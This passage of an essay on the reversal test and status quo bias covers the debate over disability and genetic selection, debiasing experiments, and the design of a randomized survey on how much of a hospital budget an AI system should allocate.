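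Sparrow considers whether the difference between acting and refraining could explain why we should conserve what we wouldn't impose, but he finds it hard to see how this differs from asserting that the status quo matters. The two do seem to differ, because keeping the present level sometimes requires action, as in the story of the poisoned water. Powell argues that genetic diversity is a real example. He expects gene-based disease to become more common under modern medicine and public health, so keeping today's distribution would require genetic engineering. He concludes that Garland-Thomson has unwittingly given new reasons for engineering the genes that children inherit. If he is right about the trend, she has to choose between preserving the present distribution and leaving it alone.

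Garland-Thomson could answer Sparrow by appealing to history. She compares conserving disability to conserving old buildings, which we value in the form we inherited. Sparrow has some sympathy for this but thinks it amounts to embracing status quo bias. He also points out that midwifery, diet and public health have already changed how many children are born with disabilities. Their disagreement resembles the one over Cohen's principle, and imagining the change in reverse can't settle it.

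Other replies question the worlds that Sparrow compares. Mertes and Hens deny that genetic selection would lead to uniformity, partly because they think it unrealistic that science could identify a single best genome. Weinberger and Greenbaum, in *Genetic Technology to Prevent Disabilities*, note that some members of the deaf community see deafness as a positive part of their culture, which casts doubt on the assumption that restoring such diversity must make some lives worse.

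### Does taking the test improve judgment?

Bostrom and Ord report no experiment in which people took the test, but a related instruction reduced bias in a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. Participants with strong views about the death penalty read two studies with opposite findings on whether it deters murder. People in this position usually think that the study supporting their own view is better. Asking participants to be objective and unbiased made little difference, but asking them whether they would have given a study the same rating if it had produced the opposite result largely removed the bias.

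That question resembles the reversal test, because it gives people a specific comparison to make instead of just telling them to be fair. But it was about the quality of evidence, and a reader can hold a study's method fixed while imagining a different result. Making people less intelligent differs from making them more intelligent in many ways that might matter. The woman would therefore find it easier to explain her answers away, so the reversal test might change fewer minds.

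The test could change respondents' minds without improving their judgment. A shy respondent might give up a sound objection because she couldn't defend it on the spot, and a glib one might keep a bad objection. To find out whether the test improves judgment, researchers would need a task with a known right answer.

For example, participants could manage a simulated reservoir whose best rate of outflow is 50, without being told that rate. Half would take over with the rate at 20 and half with it at 80. If status quo bias affected them, the first half would settle on too low a rate and the second half on too high a rate. Some participants in each half, chosen at random, would answer the reversal question before making their final choice. If they ended up closer to 50 than the others from both starting points, the test would have helped. If they overshot 50, it would only have made them more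 willing to change things.

### A survey about one AI arrangement

A survey could use the method of the status quo experiments to study opinions about AI. Take an AI system that divides part of a region's hospital budget without human approval. The parameter is the percentage of the budget that it divides. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would read that this is now 40%, and the other half that it is 50%:

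> Hospitals in the region of Marland share a yearly budget. An AI system divides [40% / 50%] of it, within legal limits, and officials divide the rest. Marland drew this percentage by lot six years ago. Other regions drew percentages from 10% to 80% at the same time and have kept them since. Experts disagree about which percentage works best.

Without the lottery, people might assume somebody had chosen the present percentage wisely, as the students may have assumed about their great-uncle's investments. The present percentage would also be the only one with a track record if there were no other regions.

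Respondents would then answer these questions, with the directions in random order:

1. All things considered, would it be good or bad for Marland to raise the AI's share by 10 percentage points? Would it be good or bad to lower it by 10 points?
2. Would it be good or bad to raise it by 30 points? Would it be good or bad to lower it by 30 points?
3. What were your main reasons for these answers?
4. What percentage would be best, and why not a little more or a little less?

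Respondents could also answer "no difference" or "don't know". The last question is for both enthusiasts and objectors. The large moves help separate people who want a little more AI from those who want as much as possible.

Both halves of the sample compare 40% with 50%, one as a rise and the other as a fall, so the pollsters can compare their answers directly.

The pollsters would also vary the conditions of the change at random, much as Immordino and colleagues varied the features of enhancement technologies. Some respondents would read nothing more. Others would read one or both of these additions:

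- **No transition costs:** "Suppose the change would cost nothing, nobody would lose a job, and staff would already know how to work with the new percentage."
- **Reversible:** "Suppose Marland could go back to its present percentage at any time, and could fully repair any harm from the change."

Pollsters need to word the test carefully because wording can change people's choices, as Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment showed. Bostrom and Ord mention that credit card companies lobbied for shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a "cash discount" instead of a "credit card surcharge". They also cite a study in which both doctors' and patients' preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer varied markedly depending on whether they read about survival or mortality. Pollsters should therefore avoid phrases like "restoring human control" and "moving forward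 with AI".

### Reading the answers

Suppose some respondents read that the present share is 40% and others read that it is 50%, and the question doesn't mention the cost or reversibility of a change. If 60% of the first group prefer 40% to 50%, compared with 45% of the second, the description of the present has made a difference of 15 points. If the gap falls to 5 points when respondents are told the change costs nothing, transition costs plausibly explain about 10 of the 15. If it falls to 9 points when they are told the change is reversible, risk plausibly explains about 6. These add up to more than 15 because some people have both reasons. The gap that remains when respondents are told the change is both free and reversible is the best estimate of how much people favour the present for its own sake.

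An imaginary region isn't a good place to look for attachment, since nobody lives there. The pollsters could add that residents have met every spring for generations to argue about the hospital budget. Half the respondents would read that changing the AI's share would end the meetings, and half that the meetings would continue. They could then look for these patterns:

| Pattern | What it points to |
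|---|---|
| People favour whichever percentage is the present one, even when change is free and reversible | Status quo bias |
| People reject both small moves, but not when change is free | Transition costs |
| People reject both small moves, but not when change is reversible | Risk |
| People reject both small moves only when change would end the meetings | Attachment |
| People want a little more than the present percentage, whichever it is | Progress bias |
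| Both halves of the sample name the same best percentage | A view about AI that doesn't depend on the present |

The written reasons help check these readings. Whoever classifies them shouldn't know which version each person read. A reason explains a double rejection only if it applies to both an increase and a decrease. "AI makes mistakes" explains why someone would reject letting the AI divide more of the budget, but not why they would also reject letting it divide less.

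A survey like this would need about 6,200 people, before adding the question about meetings. Two present percentages and four sets of conditions make eight groups, and each group would need about 780 people to give the pollsters an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the gap from 15 points to 5.

Even with that many people, the survey couldn't show whether any one respondent was biased. The pollsters could ask a respondent the same questions again with a different present share, but she would remember her first answers and might try to be consistent.

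Respondents may also ignore the conditions, as many did with the experience machine. To check that people have read the question, pollsters can ask whether Marland could reverse the change. But someone can answer correctly and still not believe that any government would give up a new system. If her refusal rests on an intuition about danger, the survey will record it without showing whether she is right. Clarke thinks the reversal test can't resolve this kind of disagreement.

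A pattern of answers also cannot show that a preference for the present is irrational. Nebel's article opens with New Coke, the sweeter drink that replaced Coca-Cola's classic formula in 1985. The new drink had done well in blind tastings, but so many customers protested that the company brought back the old one within three months. Some of them may have been fooling themselves about the taste, and others may have had good reason to want a drink they had grown up with. Both groups would favour the old drink once they could see the label, so their choices would not show which group a customer belonged to.

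Above all, the survey can't show how much of Marland's hospital budget the AI should divide. To find that out, someone would have to compare how patients fared in the regions that drew different percentages.
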